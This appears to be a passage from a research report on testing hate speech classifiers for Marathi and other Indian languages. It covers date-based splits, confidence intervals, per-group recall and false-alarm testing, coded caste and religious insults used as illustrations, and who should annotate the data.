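Hate speech changes with politics, events and slang. The Marathi tweets in MOLD and MahaHate date from 2022 at the latest, so neither dataset can show how a classifier handles terms coined since then. Splitting a dataset randomly also hides the effect of these changes, because tweets about the same quarrel end up in both the training and test sets.

Splitting the data by date gives a more realistic test score. A team trains the classifier on older posts, tests it on the newest, and compares the score with that from a random split. If the date-based score is much lower, the classifier depends heavily on topics and wording that will not last. The two test sets should have the same mix of classes, because a different mix could lower the score by itself.

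After launch, the team can label a new sample of posts every few months using the same definitions. It should also keep a fixed set of old posts and run every new version of the classifier on it. If the score holds on the old posts but falls on the new ones, the language or topics have probably changed. If both scores fall, the fault is more likely in the classifier or the way it cleans text.

The share of posts flagged each day is a useful warning sign that needs no labels. A sudden rise may mean that abuse has increased, or that the system is flagging a harmless word in the news because it resembles an insult. Moderators have to read some of the flagged posts to tell which.

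### Confidence intervals

A score from a few hundred posts is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how far chance in the choice of posts might have moved it. For accuracy, with *a* as the accuracy and *n* as the number of posts, the 95% margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

On 510 tweets, an accuracy of 97.5% has a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The margins for single classes are much wider. Only 51 test tweets in HASOC 2022 attack individuals, so a recall of 90% for that class has a margin of about 8 points, and misclassifying one more tweet lowers the recall by about 2 points.

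Macro-F1 has no equally simple formula, but a method called the bootstrap works for any score:

1. Draw 510 tweets at random from the 510 test tweets, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate macro-F1 on this sample.
3. Repeat both steps 2,000 times and sort the results.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

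To compare two classifiers, the team scores both on the same samples and records the difference for each sample. This is more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because both classifiers label the same easy and hard tweets.

The posts also need to be independent. *HateCheckHIn*'s 1,130 mixed sentences come from 113 patterns, each filled in with ten target groups. If a classifier treats all ten versions of a pattern alike, the test effectively contains only 113 items, and a score of 45% has a margin of error of 9 points instead of 3. In such cases, the team should draw whole patterns in step 1. For tweets, if some authors wrote many, it should draw all of each selected author's tweets together.

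The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test posts. It leaves out variation between training runs, which repeated fine-tuning can measure, and it doesn't correct for leakage or an unrealistic test. UnityAI-Guard's near-perfect Gujarati score, for example, has a very narrow interval because the test set was large, but that doesn't rule out either problem.

### A checklist for a published score

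- Find out what counted as a positive label and how many classes the average covers.
- Recalculate the trivial baselines from the published class counts. Check that each F1 lies between its precision and recall.
- Compare the score with that of character n-grams on the same split. If a simple method also scores above 0.95, inspect the test set before praising the model.
- Search for exact and near copies between the test set and every training source, including older versions of the same dataset.
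- Sort the test labels by post number and look for long runs.
- Recalculate precision for the prevalence expected in use, at several thresholds.
- Look for results on another dataset, on newer posts and on functional tests.
- Ask for a confidence interval and the spread over at least five training runs.

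## Hate against minorities and speech by minorities

A hate speech classifier can miss posts that attack a minority, and it can flag harmless posts by members of that minority, such as "We Adivasis will keep fighting for our rights" (Adivasis are India's tribal communities). Reducing one error can increase the other. For example, a classifier that flags every post with the word "Dalit" would catch a lot of abuse of Dalits, whom other castes long treated as untouchable, but it would also flag most of what Dalits write about caste.

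Readers can learn little from published Marathi scores about how often classifiers miss hate against minorities or wrongly flag speech by minorities. MahaHate's hate class is mostly political, and Velankar and colleagues mention only "a few samples" on minority groups and gender. Their definition of hate and their labelling rules don't name caste. The four-class test set has 500 hate tweets. If 25 of them attacked minorities or women, a classifier could miss all 25 and still have 95% recall for the class. MOLD 2.0 doesn't record which group a tweet attacks, so scores on it can't be broken down by group.

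### Datasets for particular groups

Tonneau and colleagues checked which targets five Indian hate speech datasets focus on, and found religion in four, caste in three and gender in two. Where the documentation named no focus, they inferred one from the search words used to collect the data. A dataset can therefore count as covering caste even if it contains too few caste insults to test a classifier on.

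The most useful data on caste and migration hate speech are in Tamil. Rajiakodi, Chakravarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Shared Task on Caste and Migration Hate Speech Detection*, describe a competition to detect such speech in YouTube comments. They found videos by searching for caste names, a caste dispute over a temple, and *vadakan*, a word for North Indians.

*The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) presents the tweets behind Uli, the tool that lets users filter abuse themselves. Activists and researchers answered three questions about each tweet: whether it is gendered abuse when aimed at a woman or a member of a gender or sexual minority, whether it is gendered abuse when aimed at someone else, and whether its language is explicit or aggressive. The ranges in the table cover all three questions.

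| Data | Target | Posts | Annotators | Agreement (alpha or kappa) | Best macro-F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil comments | Castes and migrants | 7,875 | Three per comment | 0.83 | 0.88 | Rajiakodi and colleagues |
| Uli, Tamil | Women, gender and sexual minorities | 7,914 | Five | 0.41 to 0.72 | 0.82 to 0.90 | Arora and colleagues |
| Uli, Hindi | Women, gender and sexual minorities | 7,714 | Six | 0.31 to 0.50 | 0.73 to 0.81 | Arora and colleagues |
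| TABHATE, Hindi | Individuals or any community | 2,020 | Three | 0.77 | Not comparable | Sharma and colleagues |

The Tamil caste result is encouraging. About 38% of the comments are hateful, so a program that never flags anything would have a macro-F1 of 0.38. The 17 teams scored between 0.66 and 0.88, and the winner combined five fine-tuned models. The harmless comments came from the same set of videos as the hateful ones, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting that people were discussing caste. This is a fairer test than MahaHate, whose harmless tweets came from public figures. However, one label covers both caste and migration, so a system could reach 0.88 while doing well on one and badly on the other.

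TABHATE is much weaker evidence. Only 243 of its tweets attack communities, a category that includes political parties. Sharma and colleagues balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by blending real ones. This also enlarged the test set from 202 examples to 476. An artificial test example may closely resemble a training example, which would inflate the scores.

*The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021) labels comments that attack someone's real or presumed faith, whatever the religion. Other projects concentrate on one community. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021) studies messages that stir up fear of Muslims in Indian WhatsApp groups, and *HP-BERT* (2025) studies hatred of Hindus. *DweshVaani* (Srivastava, 2025) also presents a model for detecting religious hate in mixed Hindi and English. A Marathi classifier needs examples of attacks on every community,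 along with harmless posts about each. If all the hateful examples concern one religion, the model can learn to flag posts for naming that religion instead of for attacking it.

Caste and religion also overlap. Most Buddhists in Maharashtra come from families of Dalit converts, so an insult to Buddhists may be about caste. Annotators should be able to record more than one ground for an insult.

Datasets cover hate against tribal communities least. One example in *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* accuses "hill people" of being enemies of every other community. The Bangla dataset *BD-SHS* (2022) puts racial hate under religion because it was rare and mostly demeaned non-Muslim ethnic groups. As a result, its labels can't be used to measure how well a classifier detects hate against these groups specifically.

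### Hate without swear words

Much of this hate depends on shared knowledge. None of these invented posts contains a swear word:

| Post, in translation | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|
| "The government's son-in-law has got another job" | The phrase can mock someone hired through reservation |
| "Give him water, but in a separate cup" | Separate cups are a practice of untouchability |
| "With that surname, of course he wants a scholarship" | The surname suggests his caste |
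| "The messengers of peace have been busy again" | This is a sarcastic name for Muslims |
| "What would people who worship stones know about science?" | This refers to Hindus |
| "Another trainload of *bhaiyyas*" | The Hindi word for "brother" is often a put-down for North Indian migrants in Maharashtra |

The Centre for Internet and Society's *Online caste hate speech*, which draws on interviews with 12 scholars and activists, traces caste abuse to ideas of "purity" and "pollution". A remark about cups or cleanliness can therefore be a caste insult, though most such remarks are not. *Bhaiyya* can also be an insult, but Hindi speakers routinely use it politely.

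Language models can learn to associate some surnames with caste. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports 93.3% accuracy for Scheduled Castes, the official category for most Dalits, when a model classified people in Bihar by name. Many names there include a caste surname, whereas names in Rajasthan gave fewer clues. These associations could help a classifier interpret the scholarship remark, but could also lead it to judge a harmless post by the name in it. Marathi surnames are often ambiguous too, and Jadhav, for example, occurs in several castes.

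Models may handle local caste terms less well. *AmchiBias* (2026) used pairs of sentences to test whether models prefer stereotypes about groups in Goa; a score of 50% means no preference. On caste, five models scored between 54% and 67% in English. In Konkani, MuRIL scored 52% and two versions of IndicBERT scored about 44%. The Konkani scores may be lower because Konkani speakers use words such as *Bamon* (Brahmin) and *Chardo* (a caste specific to Goa), which rarely appear in the models' training text. A model that associates nothing with *Chardo* may appear unbiased in this test and still fail to recognise an insult to Chardos.

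Posts about reservation are especially difficult to classify because reservation is a legitimate political subject. "End all reservations" is a policy demand, while "I won't let a quota doctor touch me" treats a whole group as incompetent, yet such posts share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The word "reservation" doesn't identify the target either, because the Marathas, a large and politically powerful community, also campaign for it.

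Length is another problem because a classifier that reads only the first 64 tokens, a limit used on Marathi tweets, could easily miss the fear speech in a long message. The WhatsApp messages in *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* average 89 words, and annotators counted a message as fear speech even if only part of it stirred up fear, for example by misinterpreting verses from the Quran or claiming that Muslims were taking over top government posts.

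Deleting digits can also remove clues. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Arora and Prabhakar, 2024) quotes an abusive post about "horrible girls" that calls them "420's".

### False alarms on identity words and reports of abuse

The best evidence on false alarms comes from Hindi. The test sentences in *HateCheckHIn* cover ten groups, including Dalits, lower castes, Hindus, Muslims, Bangladeshis and women. These are the shares of harmless sentences that each system wrongly flagged:

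| Kind of sentence | Number | First BERT classifier | Second BERT classifier | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "I live with two [group]" | 210 | 74% | 19% | 3% |
| Positive: "I love [group]" | 300 | 73% | 31% | 4% |
| Reclaimed terms: "We Adivasis will keep fighting for our rights" | 60 | 45% | 33% | 0% |
| Criticism that quotes hate | 150 | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| Criticism that refers to hate | 180 | 84% | 57% | 41% |

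The first BERT classifier seems to flag sentences because they name a group. It flagged 73% of the sentences that praise a group, but only 20% of those expressing hatred of objects such as mangoes. Perspective API rarely made this mistake, but it flagged 70% of the sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. A classifier that rarely flags harmless mentions of a group can therefore still flag people who quote abuse to report it.

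*Multilingual HateCheck* found similar problems in a model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. For Hindi in Latin letters, the model correctly classified as non-hateful 40% of positive statements about groups, 17% of criticism that quoted hate and 14% of criticism that referred to it. Its macro-F1 for Hindi, 58.1, was the lowest of the ten languages. The model was not trained on labelled Hindi. Such training might have helped, although the first BERT classifier above was trained on Hindi and did worse on positive statements.

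MahaHate labels news posts that quote hate speech as hateful, and a classifier trained on it would learn to make the same mistake. It could flag a Dalit news site's report of a caste insult, or a woman's post quoting a threat she has received. Velankar and colleagues mention only "a few" such tweets, so the effect on a trained model may be small, and relabelling them would take little time.

There is very little evidence on reclaimed terms, which are insults that a group has adopted as a name for itself. The Adivasi sentence comes from *HateCheckHIn*'s tests for reclaimed slurs, but "Adivasi" is an ordinary self-description. *Multilingual HateCheck* leaves these tests out because the English ones have no direct equivalent in most of its languages.

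All these sentences are also about minorities and were written by researchers. They don't show how a classifier treats jokes between friends, long accounts of discrimination or posts in dialect. No published study appears to have tested Marathi classifiers on posts by members of minorities.

### A test by target group

*HateCheckHIn* also reports accuracy by target group. The first BERT classifier was right on 64% of the sentences about Muslims but only 24% of those about Bangladeshis. Perspective API's accuracy ranged from 51% for sentences about the British to 80% for those about homosexuals, and was 54% for those about Dalits. Each figure combines hateful and harmless sentences, so a low score could mean missed hate, false alarms or both. A Marathi test should report recall and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless posts flagged) separately for each group.

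Suppose that a team collects 200 hateful and 200 harmless posts for each of six groups and gets these invented results:

| Group | Hateful posts flagged | Recall | Harmless posts flagged | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindus | 160 | 80% | 30 | 15% | 82.5% |
| Muslims | 170 | 85% | 90 | 45% | 70% |
| Dalits | 110 | 55% | 70 | 35% | 60% |
| Adivasis | 100 | 50% | 20 | 10% | 70% |
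| Migrants from other states | 130 | 65% | 16 | 8% | 78.5% |
| Women | 150 | 75% | 40 | 20% | 77.5% |
| All | 820 | 68% | 266 | 22% | 73% |

The classifier is 70% accurate on posts about Muslims and on posts about Adivasis, but it flags nearly half the harmless posts about Muslims and misses half the attacks on Adivasis. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those attacks, but it would also flag more harmless posts about Muslims. Adding harmless posts about Muslims and hateful posts about Adivasis to the training data would be better. For Dalits, both error rates are high, so moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

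With 200 posts per group, a recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The difference in recall between Dalits and Adivasis could therefore be chance, but the difference between Muslims and Adivasis is too large to be chance. With 50 posts per group, the margin would double to 14 points.

The hateful posts should be of two kinds. The first kind uses sentences that are identical except for the name of the group, so any difference in the results comes from the name. The second uses attacks specific to a group, such as the remark about the separate cup, which makes no sense as an insult to women or migrants. The second kind is needed because a classifier could treat "I hate [group]" equally for all six groups and still miss most real caste abuse.

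The harmless posts should include neutral mentions, group members' statements about themselves, and posts that report or condemn abuse. Some can be close counterparts of hateful posts. *HateCheck* (2020), for example, pairs "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants". The team should score each kind separately. If most of the 90 flagged posts about Muslims are news reports, the rule for quotations is a likely cause. If most are neutral mentions, the classifier is probably reacting to the word "Muslim". To collect posts by minorities, the team should ask members of each group to contribute their own, because guessing group membership from surnames would be unreliable and intrusive.

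### Who should label the posts

Papers usually describe annotators by language and education, as the MahaHate and TABHATE papers do. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes its annotators as students who received a small payment. Native speakers annotated the Hindi data, and students from Gujarat annotated the English data.

Rajiakodi and colleagues report that their annotators came from both marginalised and dominant castes, were aged 20 to 45, and varied in gender and profession. Their high agreement, an alpha of 0.83, suggests that people from different castes can apply a shared definition of caste hate. But the paper gives no separate figures for each caste group, so it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements were related to caste.

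For Uli, people with direct experience shaped the definition too. Arora and colleagues consulted over 30 activists and researchers before recruiting annotators, some of them Dalit, Muslim or transgender. The strongest argument for this approach is that such people know which polite-sounding phrases are insults. There is some evidence that their labels also produce better classifiers. Arora and colleagues cite a study of English tweets in which systems trained on feminist activists' labels outperformed those trained on amateurs' labels.

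Community members may also want a different balance between missing hate and hiding harmless posts. Those consulted for Uli accepted that the tool might hide too much, because it hides posts only from the user who installs it. The same labels would be risky on a platform that removes posts for everyone, because minorities write some of the posts it would remove.

Inconsistent labeling is a serious objection. For the English tweets, agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.26 on whether a post is abuse when aimed at a woman or a member of a gender or sexual minority. Arora and colleagues found that annotators interpreted the same post differently because they imagined different contexts for it. But some of the disagreement looks like confusion. The paper's final instructions appear to swap the explanations of the first two questions. Most annotators more often called a post abusive only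 when it was aimed at a woman or a minority member, but three of the 17 listed in the appendix showed the opposite pattern. Some annotators also accidentally received the same posts again and gave five of them a different label every time.

The method also takes a lot of time and work. Developing the guidelines took three months of repeated trial labelling, and only 16 of the 20 annotators stayed to the end. About 79% of the Hindi tweets were each labelled by only one person. Arora and colleagues doubt that a project covering ten languages instead of three could have a core team that includes speakers of every language. The annotators also had to read the kind of abuse that many of them had experienced.

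A few activists cannot speak for a whole community. Most of Uli's annotators came from large cities, so a rural Dalit woman might judge some posts differently. Tattle's *AI safety benchmark dataset*, made with experts from Indian organisations, carries a similar warning that its findings do not represent all Indian languages or every form of sexual crime and hate in Hindi.

A Marathi team could limit the cost by asking community members to label only the test set. The six-group test above has 2,400 posts. Three annotators per post, at a minute per judgement, would need 120 hours of paid work, far less than labelling a training set the size of MahaHate. General annotators should label a few hundred of the same posts, and the team should publish everyone's labels separately. If Dalit annotators agree with one another but not with the general annotators, the training labels are probably missing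 something. If the Dalit annotators disagree among themselves, the team should first check whether the labelling question is clear.
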